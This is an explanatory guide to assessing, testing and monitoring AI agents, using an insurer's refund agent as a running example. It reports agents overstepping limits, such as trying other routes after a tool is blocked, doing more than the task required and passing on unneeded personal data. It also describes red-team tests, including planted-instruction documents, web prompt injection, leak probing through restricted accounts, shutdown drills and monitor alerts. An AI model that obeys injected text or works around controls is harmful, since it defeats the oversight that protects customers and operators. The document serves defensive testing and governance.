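#### Setting gates

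With a minimum across all seven domains, a gap in training records counts as much as having no way to stop an agent. Gates are more selective because each is a score that an organisation must reach in a particular domain before it does a particular thing. The insurer could set different gates for different kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | Scores the insurer must have | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts text for staff to check | At least 2 for identity and 3 for oversight | Ready |
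| Pays customers within enforced caps | At least 3 for identity, runtime controls, tools, oversight and incident response | Not ready, because of incident response |

This result is more useful than a score of 3.3 or 1 because the insurer learns that it is ready for agents that draft letters, and which weakness to fix before it is ready for agents that pay customers. The gates leave out workforce and compliance because weaknesses there usually cause damage more slowly. A company whose agents make high-risk decisions under the EU AI Act would also need a compliance gate.

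Naik and colleagues similarly combine gates with a continuous score. They set gates for safety capabilities where strength elsewhere cannot offset a weakness, and let other capabilities raise the score in any order. In their trial, the thresholds determined the agents' levels, not the scoring weights. The trial was small, but it suggests that assessors should spend more time choosing gates than adjusting weights.

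An average is still useful for following one company over time, or for comparing departments that answered the same questions. It can also summarise several similar questions within a domain, such as five about different parts of staff training. Krisper's warning about unequal steps in risk scores applies here, so the insurer shouldn't read much into a rise from 3.3 to 3.4. The insurer should always report the lowest domain score next to the average.

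### Do maturity models measure the right things?

All these calculations assume that the domain scores are meaningful. *The CASE Framework* questions this assumption and criticises maturity models for counting activities that may not suit the agents. It bases its objection on four things that need governing, each with its own kind of failure and an established science for dealing with it.

| What needs governing | Typical failure | Where the remedies come from |
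|---|---|---|
| A single agent | It drifts from its goal | Control theory, which keeps machines on target through feedback |
| Agents that interact | One agent's error spreads to others | The study of complex adaptive systems |
| People who supervise agents | Agents do more than people can check | Cybernetics, the study of regulation |
| All the agents a company runs | Quality falls without anyone noticing | Site reliability engineering, which keeps large software services running |

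The argument is easiest to see in human oversight. *The CASE Framework* borrows a principle from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with. For agents, this becomes a condition on capacity:

human capacity × the gain from tools that help reviewers ≥ the variety of what the agents do

The condition has to hold at the busiest time, not just on average. In a normal month, the insurer's staff check 60 refunds a day, which takes two hours. If cancellations triple in January, they have 180 a day to check, which takes six hours. A team with three hours a day available would have adequate oversight in December, but in January it would be approving refunds without checking them properly. If a questionnaire covered only whether people review risky refunds, the insurer would get the same score in both months.

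Deploying agents successfully can create the same problem. Ten agents can form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a hundred can form 4,950. A company that makes it easy to release new agents may therefore raise its operations score while its reviewers fall further behind. *The CASE Framework* calls this the "zero-touch deployment paradox" and recommends funding deployment and oversight together.

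To support the objection, the paper classifies 62 documented agent failures and reports that 82% involved more than one of the four areas. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figure depends on which secondary areas the coders recorded, and two AI models from different companies agreed poorly about those. On average, only about 17% of the secondary areas chosen by either model were chosen by both.

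Two of the paper's predictions were also wrong. It predicted that a substantial share of failures would arise mainly from interacting agents or human oversight, but only 15% did. That share is low partly because the method assigns each failure to the earliest area that could have stopped it, usually the single agent. The paper also predicted that human oversight would be the weakest area in public deployments, but the weakest was the control of interacting agents.

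*The CASE Framework*, an alternative to ordinary maturity models, also relies on counting. It lists 36 kinds of mechanism, such as spending limits and shutdown drills, and an organisation's score in each area depends largely on how many it uses and how widely. The list improves on ordinary models because it reflects a theory of how agents fail, but a company could still raise its score by adding mechanisms that do little for its own agents.

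CASE can also penalise a company for lacking controls it may not need. All 35 public deployments fell into the lowest band, mainly because none showed any mechanism for controlling interactions between agents. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate, so some of those companies may have had little need for such mechanisms. A company with one isolated agent and perfect scores in every other area would get an index of only 0.30. It would be fairer to mark interactions between agents as not applicable for such a company, as Naik and colleagues do for delegation when an agent doesn't work with others.

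No independent organisation has yet tested the CASE instrument in the field, and the paper invites others to test it. One of its three authors works at AI71, an AI company, and the framework draws on the authors' experience running agent platforms. That experience makes the mechanisms more credible as engineering, but it doesn't show that higher scores lead to fewer failures.

Many questionnaires do count controls without testing whether they are suitable, but it is better to improve the questions than to abandon maturity models. Counting controls is a reasonable start, because an organisation with none cannot have suitable ones. The OWASP grid already includes a rough test of suitability, because its governance requirements depend on the type of agent. Assessors can add a more precise test to any model by asking which failure each control would catch and whether it would catch it in time.

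Asking that question would change the insurer's result. Oversight scored 4 because staff approve the riskiest refunds, but if they can check only half of them in January, a 2 would be more accurate. The mean would fall only from 3.3 to 3.0, but the insurer would also miss the gate for oversight, even for agents that only draft text. It could assign more reviewers in January or hold refunds until someone has time to check them.

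## Testing whether the controls work

The insurer scored 4 for runtime controls because the payment system enforces its caps on refunds. If the assessors learned this from a settings page, they know that someone entered a daily limit of €20,000, but not that the limit works. It might not cover some types of payment, or the day's running total might reset to zero whenever the system restarts. An engineer could find out in an afternoon by trying to exceed the limit in a copy of the system.

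### A ladder of evidence

Evidence that a control works ranges from a written promise to a test by outsiders. Each stronger form rules out some of the ways the control could fail.

| Evidence | For the refund agent's daily cap | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rules limit refunds to €20,000 a day | Nobody has built the cap |
| Configuration | The payment system has a limit of €20,000 | The limit misses some types of payment |
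| Log from real runs | Refunds have never exceeded €20,000 in a day | The agent has never tried to pay more |
| Test by the team | Engineers tried to exceed the cap, and the system refused | They tested only the failures they had thought of |
| Test by outsiders | People who did not build the cap also failed to exceed it | The system has changed since |

A year of logs without a breach may only mean that nothing tried to exceed the cap. *CAGE-1* also distinguishes a record of what happened from proof that a boundary held. Logs are much better evidence if they include attempts that the system refused.

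Naik and colleagues rank evidence in a similar way in their scale for released agents. A rating based on documentation gets half credit, one based on code or configuration usually gets 70%, and one based on the developer's own test runs gets 85%. Only a test by the assessor or an independent party gets full credit. These percentages are conventions, not estimates of how often each kind of evidence is right, but the order makes sense. For example, the code may contain an approval step that a setting switches off in live use, and only running the agent would reveal this.

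The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, describes a case much like the insurer's in its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, where the risk is an unauthorised refund. The evidence starts with the settings that restrict the payment tool, followed by records of the agent's tool calls and then an independent test that attempts forbidden actions.

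Some controls need less than the top grade of evidence. The insurer could accept a policy and a few examples for the tone of its agent's letters, but it should test the payment caps and the stop button. If a test result is missing for either of those, good results elsewhere shouldn't make up for it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* similarly marks an agent as incomplete, and blocks its release, until someone supplies the required evidence.

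### Requesting actions that the system should refuse

The simplest test is to ask the agent to do something forbidden. The insurer can take its list of forbidden actions from the risk register and the agent's permissions. For example, the refund agent should not pay €150 without approval, pay twice on one policy or open the claims database. Before each request, the tester writes down the expected result, so that nobody can later describe a partial failure as a success.

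The tester should try each request both through the agent and directly on the payment system, using the agent's credentials. If someone asks the agent for a €5,000 refund and it declines, the test shows only that the model declined on that occasion. The request never reached the payment system, so the cap is still untested. The tester should also include some permitted refunds, because a system that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

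Naik and colleagues set minimum tests for five safety behaviours. These tests are a good starting point for an organisation without its own test plan.

| Behaviour | Minimum test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs come to an end | Tasks that would otherwise never finish | The configured limit ends every one |
| The agent reports failures | 10 tool errors, timeouts or garbled replies | The user learns what the agent did and did not do |
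| Outside text cannot give orders | 20 documents with planted instructions, from a published set that the developer has not used | No planted instruction leads to a consequential action |
| Consequential actions stay under control | At least one scenario for every tool that can have serious effects | No action goes ahead without the promised approval or limit |
| Generated code stays isolated | 10 programs that try to reach outside their workspace | The system contains every attempt |

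IMDA also recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows procedures, calls the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. It advises examining the whole workflow as well as the final output. For example, the refund agent might pay the correct amount after reading a medical report it had no reason to open, and a test of the amount alone would not detect that.

Agents that affect each other also need to be tested together. For example, a tester should change a customer's bank details through the customer service agent and then request a refund from the refund agent, because each agent could pass its own tests while the two together still paid a fraudster.

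### Repeating the runs

An agent may refuse a request once and accept the same request later. Naik and colleagues therefore require at least five runs of each scenario and count a single failed run as a failure overall.

Five runs are still few for anything that depends on the model's judgement. An agent that fails one time in five would pass all five about a third of the time. Even 100 clean runs, if they are independent, could still come from an agent with a true failure rate of about 3%. A mistake the agent makes once in 1,000 refunds would probably not appear in 100 runs, but with 540 unreviewed refunds a day it would happen roughly every other day. The insurer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

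Real customers write in many different ways, so repeating one email 3,000 times would not be enough. IMDA recommends varied test data and repeated runs with small changes to the input to see whether the agent's behaviour stays stable. Software can check the structured parts of the results, such as the amount paid and the tool used, while people or another model can judge the parts that have no single right answer.

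Caps in ordinary code take much less work to test because the code normally gives the same result for the same input. Testers can spend the time saved on awkward cases, such as a refund of exactly €100, one of €100.01, and two that arrive at the same moment when only one fits under the daily cap. This is another reason to enforce a limit in the payment system rather than in the agent's instructions.

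### Checking access boundaries

City Developments, a Singaporean property company, has an internal agentic system that answers employees' questions about the business. The company considered data leakage a key risk, since an employee might use the system to obtain figures they had no right to see. The AI consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the system for such leaks, and IMDA describes the method.

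Knovel set up a grid of seven user accounts and four business domains, giving 28 combinations to check. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and held conversations that moved gradually and indirectly towards forbidden subjects. For example, someone with access only to property data might end up asking about a hotel's revenue for the last quarter. The testers also checked whether the system's tendency to be helpful would lead it to supply hidden details of its own set-up.

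They then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. This step is essential with a language model, because a revenue figure given to a restricted user may be real or invented, and only the comparison shows which. IMDA's description does not include a leak rate, so the case is more useful as an example of method than as evidence of how well such boundaries hold.

The insurer could use the same grid to test agents that employees share. It would need two accounts, one for a claims handler who is allowed to read medical reports and one for a marketing colleague who isn't. If the colleague can get a diagnosis through the handler's agent, the system is checking the agent's permissions but not those of the person asking. The insurer can test 28 combinations by hand, but a company with 50 roles and 20 kinds of data would have 1,000 and would need to automate the tests or start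 with the most sensitive data.

### Trials with computer-use agents

Computer-use agents are harder to test because they can take so many different actions. Google ran trials of them with three Singaporean agencies, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency. According to IMDA, the trials covered three possible public-sector uses: checking the quality of government websites, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

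In the chatbot trial, the team used realistic prompts of different lengths, languages and formats. The agent handled the languages and formats well, but it struggled to reproduce long responses accurately because it relied on screenshots. It also worked with real chatbots, some in a staging environment, so the team could see how it dealt with slow pages and usage limits. A test with short, tidy prompts on a simplified page would probably have missed these problems.

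The social assistance trial tested whether the agent would leave out personal details that an application did not need. It included them in a significant number of cases. Judging by the logs of its reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on everything it had received. These explanations are tentative, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The team could test them by changing the instructions and running the same applications again.

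The trials also covered hostile content on outside websites. The agent sometimes followed an instruction to visit an arbitrary web address. Suggested remedies include a list of approved websites and better prompts. The list is safer because the system can enforce it.

IMDA does not report failure rates for these trials, and an agent available today may do better or worse. The lessons about method are likely to last longer than the results. One of these lessons is that the threat depends on the task. An agent that tests chatbots has to read their replies, so a malicious chatbot was an obvious danger for that use and much less relevant to the others.

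### Practising a shutdown

Organisations need to practise using a stop button because it involves people as well as software. Naik and colleagues define an emergency stop as one that halts work already in progress. A button that blocks new refunds but lets queued payments go out would not meet that definition.

The insurer could run the drill on a copy of the system first, then repeat it on the live agent at a quiet time. The duty manager would know about the drill, but the clerk who receives the alert would not. An observer would note when the fault began, when someone noticed, when they pressed the button and when the last payment left. The drill suits AIUC's recommendation to measure how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse an agent's errors.

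An organisation can use these times to estimate how much a fault could cost. If the agent makes 60 payments an hour and staff need 40 minutes to notice and stop it, it will issue about 40 more refunds. At €100 or less each, these would cost up to €4,000. A faulty agent might pay much faster than usual, and then the daily cap would be the only real limit on the loss.

The drill should include difficult cases, because a failure in a drill does less harm than one in a real emergency. It should check whether any sub-agents keep working after the main agent stops, and whether a clerk can press the stop button at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without an engineer. It should also check whether the system holds large refunds or lets them through when the people who approve them are offline, and whether the agent pays the same customers again when the owner restarts it.

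### Tracing an action back to a person

To test accountability, an auditor can pick one payment and ask staff to reconstruct how it was made. Staff should be able to find the customer's request, the agent and version that handled it, the permissions the agent used, the rule it applied, anyone who approved an exception, and the person who owns the agent. If the trail ends at a shared account or a departed employee, the control has failed, even if the log is detailed.

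The auditor should choose the payment from the bank statement rather than the agent's log, because any payment the system failed to record would be missing from the log.

AIUC advises organisations to reconstruct events from records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and approvals, not from the model's stated reasoning. *CAGE-1* adds the useful step of replaying an action under changed conditions. If the system refused a €150 refund because it lacked approval, it should refuse the same refund again when nothing has changed and allow it once a manager has approved it. If it still refuses after approval, the missing approval was not the real reason for the refusal.

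### Testing the reviewers

Staff who approve an agent's actions are a control too, and the insurer can test them like any other. IMDA suggests three measures: how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

The rejection rate, or override rate, is the hardest to interpret because it depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how often reviewers notice. A 1% override rate could come from an agent that is wrong 1% of the time with reviewers who catch every mistake, or from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time with reviewers who catch a tenth of its mistakes. IMDA warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is rarely wrong.

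Planted errors can show whether reviewers catch mistakes. IMDA does not include them among its measures, but they are a natural addition. The insurer would add some refunds it knows are wrong to the approval queue and count how many the reviewers reject. For example, staff might check 1,200 genuine refunds a month and correctly reject 12 of them, while the insurer also plants 40 errors.

| | Attentive reviewers | Inattentive reviewers |
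|---|---|---|
| Genuine refunds rejected | 12 of 1,200 | 12 of 1,200 |
| Planted errors caught | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Estimated share of errors caught | 75% | 10% |
| Estimated errors among the genuine refunds | 16 | 120 |
| Estimated errors that reviewers approved | 4 | 108 |

The override rate is 1% in both columns, but one team let through about four bad refunds and the other more than a hundred. These estimates are rough because, with only 40 planted errors, a result of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 85%. The method also works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones. The payment system must block the planted refunds even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not which ones.

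Response times also need careful interpretation. An experienced clerk may need only ten seconds for a simple cancellation, but taking ten seconds for every case, including a disputed refund of €12,000, is more worrying. The insurer should compare times for easy and difficult refunds instead of setting a single minimum, which clerks could meet by leaving the screen open.

A reviewer whose decisions differ from everyone else's may still be doing the job well. A clerk who rejects five times as many refunds as anyone else may handle the disputed cases, or may be the only person reading the requests. Assigning cases at random for a few weeks would make the comparison between reviewers fairer. If the whole team has stopped paying attention, nobody will stand out, and only the planted errors will show the problem.

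### How reliable are the grades?

Assessors also have to turn the evidence into a grade, and they may disagree. AgentStripes, Naik and colleagues' scale for released agents, is one of the few agent maturity models whose developers have measured agreement between assessors.

None of the 30 agents in the trial received more than two of the seven stripes. Two was the most any agent could receive, because the judges, panels of three language models, graded only code and documentation, and higher levels require evidence from runs. The result therefore does not show that public agents are badly made.

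The reliability results are more informative. When a second panel judged the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels held. When the evidence changed too, only 11 of 22 held, which is no better than chance. Even with different evidence, when both panels rated a capability, they still gave it exactly the same rating 84% of the time. The levels changed mainly because a panel sometimes did not have the file it needed to judge a required safeguard, and one such gap can change the whole level.

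Missing files are also why the researchers could not settle the level of 12 agents. In every case, the material was in the repository but not in the selection the judges received. An organisation can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which files each required control depends on, and by letting assessors ask for anything that is missing.

All the judges in the trial belonged to one family of models, so they may share blind spots, and no human graded the agents for comparison. Software confirmed that 99% of the passages the judges quoted were in the files, but nobody has checked whether those passages supported the ratings. Naik and colleagues also revised their rules after seeing early results. Under the earlier rules, 26 agents had one stripe and four had two. Under the final rules, nine had none, 20 had one and one had two, with unsettled cases counted at their lowest possible level.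 Nobody has shown that agents with more stripes fail less often.

### Outside assurance and agent certification

A team that tests its own work may avoid the tests it expects to fail, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from an audit, which it describes as examining a system's results for violations, usually after release. Assurance, as the paper uses the term, also examines how people built and run the system, can begin much earlier, and ends with recommendations for improving it.

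Their method combines interviews with everyone from leaders to users, a rubric of good practice and a standard report. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, and then interviewed six experts. They found specific problems in both systems, but two cases are only early evidence, and neither system was described as an agent. Outsiders may also lack access to important data that the organisation's own staff can usually get.

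AIUC-1 is probably the most prominent certificate for agents. The company behind it, AIUC, drew attention in July 2025 as a start-up that insures against damage by agents (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The certificate covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. It applies to particular agents, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system.

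#### What the certificate tests

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The company seeking the certificate chooses which agents to include. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them, and then tests the agents for problems such as data leaks, false statements and unsafe tool calls. An accredited audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agents conform to AIUC-1. Sigman works for Schellman, one of the accredited firms.

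Another audit firm, Sensiba, says the process includes a review of live code, settings and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts. This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, since someone has tried to make the agent misbehave. But the depth varies. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

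#### Who pays

The company that wants the certificate chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business, which could make them less strict. More unusually, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the bigger concern and compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

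AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. The argument has some merit, but only for agents that AIUC insures and only up to the losses it bears itself. If a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC earns a fee and risks little except its reputation. AIUC also has a simpler conflict of interest, because it helps a company fix its weaknesses and then tests whether the fixes work. The result would be more convincing if a separate organisation did the testing.

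#### How long a result holds

The AIUC-1 audit is annual, with new technical tests every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The Alliance lets certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, so AIUC-1 is better suited to products that change often. The Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the stages of ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

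Even three months between tests can be too long if the supplier changes the model in the meantime. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new review, including new models, prompts, tools, permissions and approval limits. Naik and colleagues set a stricter rule for their own grades, which lapse with every new release. Ratings based on test runs also lapse when the model behind the agent changes, and every test should be repeated at least once a year.

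AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser notes, so a supplier could certify its simplest product and advertise the certificate beside all its products. A buyer should therefore ask which agent, model version, tools and data the certificate covers. The buyer should also request the latest quarterly results as well as the annual report.

The buyer's own settings also matter. Suppose the insurer replaces its refund agent with a certified one that passed its tests with a €50 limit and a different payment provider. Once the insurer raises the limit to €100 and connects its own bank account, the certificate no longer describes the system in use. The insurer should at least repeat the forbidden-refund tests and the shutdown drill on its own installation before the agent pays anyone.

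## Deciding, rolling out and reassessing

The insurer now has a rating for its refund agent, a score for its own readiness and the results of its tests. It must decide what the agent may do, and revisit that decision whenever the agent or the business around it changes.

### Four possible decisions

The decision depends on whether the residual risk is within the insurer's risk appetite and whether the insurer meets the minimum scores it set for this kind of agent.

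| Decision | When it fits | Company example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The risk is acceptable and the organisation reaches its minimum scores | Dayos lets its agent resolve password resets |
| Approve with limits | The risk is acceptable only if the agent does less | OCBC's agents draft memos but make no decisions about clients |
| Delay | A specific gap stands in the way, and someone can close it | MSD withholds its highest levels of agency until it has software to enforce its policies |
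| Refuse | No affordable control makes the risk acceptable, or ordinary software would do the job better | Dayos keeps its agent away from production releases |

An organisation that delays an agent should name the gap, the person who will close it and the date. Otherwise the team won't know what to fix and may go ahead without telling anyone. A refusal need not be permanent. Dayos told IMDA that it will reconsider some of the work it now bars agents from doing once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in live use.

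Agents already running before the assessment need a decision too. Hsu and colleagues label an agent "unprofiled" if nobody has specified its limits or what happens when it cannot continue. The organisation must then fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk. This rule is useful because it is easiest to leave an old agent as it is.

### Who signs for the remaining risk

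IMDA warns that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. The person who signs off on that risk should be the one who would answer for the loss. For the refund agent, that is the head of customer service, or an executive for larger losses. Risk staff should record their advice, including any objections, but shouldn't accept the risk themselves.

The possible loss depends on the organisation as well as the agent. If someone on weekend duty stops a faulty agent on the first day, the daily cap limits the loss to €20,000, but over an unattended weekend the loss could reach €40,000. An owner authorised to accept losses of up to €25,000 could therefore sign only if the organisation has that weekend cover.

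The signed record should state the agent's version, the largest loss the signatory accepts, any conditions and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, the acceptance could still be in force years after the signatory has left.

### How a weak score limits autonomy

If the organisation has a weakness that affects many agents, it should limit all of them until someone fixes the weakness. The insurer could use rules like these.

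| Readiness gap | Limit until someone closes it |
|---|---|
| Agents share keys, so logs cannot show which one acted | Read-only access |
| Limits exist only in the agents' instructions | Agents draft, and staff carry out the actions |
| There is no incident plan | Agents prepare payments, and staff make them |
| There is a plan, but nobody is on call at weekends | Agents make payments only on weekdays |
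| Staff have never restored deleted records | Agents cannot delete anything |
| Reviewers cannot keep up at busy times | The system holds cases until someone has time to check them |

The insurer scored 1 for incident response, so its refund agent can only prepare refunds for now. This takes 18 more staff hours a day than having staff approve only the riskiest tenth of refunds. The extra work is a good reason to write and practise an incident plan quickly, and to keep the existing refund team until the agent has permission to pay.

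A team with good controls may object to being restricted because of weaknesses elsewhere. For example, a company-wide ban on weekend payments makes little sense if customer service already has its own weekend rota. The insurer could grant an exception if the team demonstrates the control for its own agent, but a promise to add it later shouldn't be enough.

### GovTech's rollout of coding assistants

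Singapore's GovTech widened access to agents as it built the controls for them. In October 2025 it gave its developers two coding assistants, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, and added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA, GovTech first tested for common problems such as hallucination, manipulation of the agent and compromised tool servers.

In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, because they were a smaller group and easier to train than developers across government. Employees could use the assistants only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers.

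During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, tried out a process that let developers connect to approved MCP servers from an isolated container, and tested the guardrails by attacking them. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA described it. Access would go to developers in other government agencies, then to vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers would get the approved tools first, starting with the design tool Figma.

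When users, systems and tools are restricted separately, staff have a good idea of the cause if problems appear after one restriction ends. The insurer could do the same by starting its refund agent on home insurance cancellations only, with its most experienced clerks and a cap of €30 per refund.

An organisation can start with low-risk systems only if it knows which systems those are. In GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* (2026), GovTech Singapore's chief technology officer, Chang Sau Sheong, called code classification essential to keeping AI-written code safe. He said that most Singaporean public agencies were still experimenting with coding assistants, which is the second of five levels of AI engineering. According to GovTech's *Building better, faster*, the tools available to an engineer depend on the engineer's role and the code's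 sensitivity.

#### Approval fatigue

GovTech found that constant requests for approval put too much strain on developers, so it let them run the assistants in sandboxes built into their operating systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the general approach, in which actions inside the sandbox go ahead automatically and the agent has to ask for approval only when an action would reach outside it.

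Other research supports GovTech's change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make the command's effect clear. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or deadlines more than trust in the agent.

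An organisation should set the sandbox's boundary centrally rather than let each user write their own rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), user-written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval in an initial randomised sample of 94 people. Even participants who approved actions step by step accepted 40% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts. The organisation should also keep reviewing the agents' results, because practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but still did more than the task required.

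#### Friction

GovTech's process for approving tools was also too cumbersome at first. Developers had to set up complex containers on their own machines and run supporting infrastructure. Where it could, GovTech replaced these with the coding tools' own sandboxes and a gateway that the internet company Cloudflare manages. This makes GovTech more dependent on its suppliers, but it is probably worthwhile because developers tend to work around controls that slow them down too much.

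IMDA gives no figures for incidents, approvals or time saved. The case shows that a large public body can stage a rollout this way, but not how much harm the staging prevented.

### Monitoring after launch

IMDA advises organisations to decide what they want from monitoring before choosing what to log. They might want to step in while an agent is working, find the cause of a fault or audit the agent later. They should prioritise high-risk actions such as payments and database changes. For the refund agent, the insurer should log every attempted payment, including those the system refused, in a store where nobody can delete the record of a failure.

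Alerts can come from fixed thresholds, statistical tests for unusual behaviour, or a second agent that monitors the first. Fixed thresholds are the easiest to test and explain, so the insurer should start with those. Each alert needs a response proportionate to the danger.

| What the monitoring shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Clerks correct the agent twice as often as usual in one week | Engineers investigate at the next weekly review |
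| The agent calls the payment tool ten times for one refund | The system holds that refund until a clerk has checked it |
| The agent has used half its daily cap by 10 a.m. | The system pauses all payments, and the duty manager decides whether to resume |
| The agent tries to open the claims database | The system stops the agent and withdraws its credentials, and staff begin the incident procedure |

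The last two responses start automatically because the agent could make many more payments before anyone read a message. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a customer management system, where alerts trigger a "circuit breaker" that suspends the agent. A false alarm would do little harm here, delaying some refunds for an hour or two, but it would do much more if the agent's job were to block card fraud.

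*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria before deployment, so that a team can't loosen a threshold after seeing an awkward result. It also warns against repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical test. If a daily test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 working days is 64%. A team can instead use a statistical method designed for repeated checks, or a simple operational limit, such as using no more than half the cap by 10 a.m.

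#### Indicators for the risk committee

A risk committee cannot read logs, and a report with 40 measures would probably get little attention. Four would cover most of what the insurer's committee needs:

- the largest loss each high-risk agent could cause before someone stopped it, compared with the risk appetite
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch
- the time from the start of a fault to the agent's last wrong action, in drills and real incidents
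- the number of agents still running after their review or risk acceptance has expired.

The committee should agree in advance what it will do if an indicator gets worse. For example, if reviewers catch fewer than half the planted errors, the committee could halve each reviewer's caseload or reduce the agent's permissions.

Poor review can also raise an agent's autonomy without anyone changing a setting. Hsu and colleagues count a person as approving an agent's material actions only if the approval logs show real review, with people taking time over requests and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as one level more autonomous. By that standard, if the insurer's clerks approve every refund above €100 without checking it, the committee should treat the agent as one that pays large refunds by itself. Hsu and colleagues add that these measures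 still need calibration, and that staff need protection from managers who would use them to punish people.

### What reopens an assessment

A new model version, tool, data source, business use or rule can make an assessment out of date, and so can an incident. IMDA sorts changes by risk so that each gets a suitable review.

| Review | Kind of change | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small changes that leave the agent's tools, permissions and purpose alone | Engineers reword its confirmation email |
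| Full | A new model version, tool or data source, or more autonomy | The supplier releases a new version of the model |
| Immediate reassessment | A serious incident, or a change that affects high-stakes decisions | A manager starts using the agent to settle disputed claims |

In a light review, one engineer could run a standard set of test refunds and a colleague could approve the change. A full review would repeat the rating and the relevant control tests before the change goes live. In an immediate reassessment, the insurer would also suspend the affected function until it had a new decision.

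Even a light review needs tests, because a small change in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. These tests can be narrow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other physical systems, recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation only for changes to such things as physical authority or core behaviour.

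A new business use can have legal consequences even if the software stays the same. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), changing the intended purpose of a high-risk system is a substantial modification under the EU AI Act and requires a new conformity assessment. One of its examples is a system that moves from supporting decisions to making them.

New rules usually allow more time. Singapore's AI guidelines for financial firms, for example, allow a year before the first requirements apply, according to Digital Policy Alert, so an insurer there can spread out its reviews. A proposal, such as the July white paper on safeguards for financial agents, can wait for the next scheduled review. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the white paper as an industry-developed framework.

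#### Changes that are easy to miss

A change to one agent can affect another. If the customer service agent gains the power to update bank details, the refund agent becomes riskier even though it hasn't changed. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) proposes recording every prompt, model, tool and agent as a separate item with its own version and its links to other items. Software can then trace which agents a change might affect. Quessada-Vial tried this on configurations from three agent frameworks, so how well it would work in a company with hundreds of agents is still unclear.

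Suppliers may also change a model without notice. The insurer can check for this by running the same test refunds every night and comparing the results with earlier ones. It should compare how much the results vary as well as their average. In one of Iyer's scenarios, an updated model's outputs have the same average as before but vary more, and a system that depends on them begins to fail occasionally. Staff take weeks to find the cause because the fault looks like an ordinary bug in that system.

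### Responding to an incident

The insurer should write its incident procedure before the refund agent pays anyone. The order of the steps matters, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence or let the agent carry on by another route.

1. **Stop the agent.** This includes any queued payments and sub-agents. The refund team then switches to the manual procedure.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Blocking a single tool may not be enough, because agents try to find another way after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes.
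3. **Preserve the evidence.** Engineers copy the logs, instructions, memory and model version before they restart or rebuild anything.
4. **Reverse the actions.** Staff list the affected payments from the bank statement, and correct any other records that relied on them.
5. **Revise the rating.** The owner and risk staff work out which assumption was wrong, and whether other agents depend on it too.

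Compliance staff should start work as soon as someone stops the agent, because the 72-hour period for reporting a personal data breach may already have started.

Reversing every action may not be worthwhile. If the agent overpaid 300 customers by €40 each, the insurer has lost €12,000. To recover it, staff would need to write to 300 people who did nothing wrong, and some would refuse to pay. The owner might reasonably write off small overpayments and pursue only large ones. The agent should not make the corrections itself, because whatever caused the first mistake could easily cause a second.

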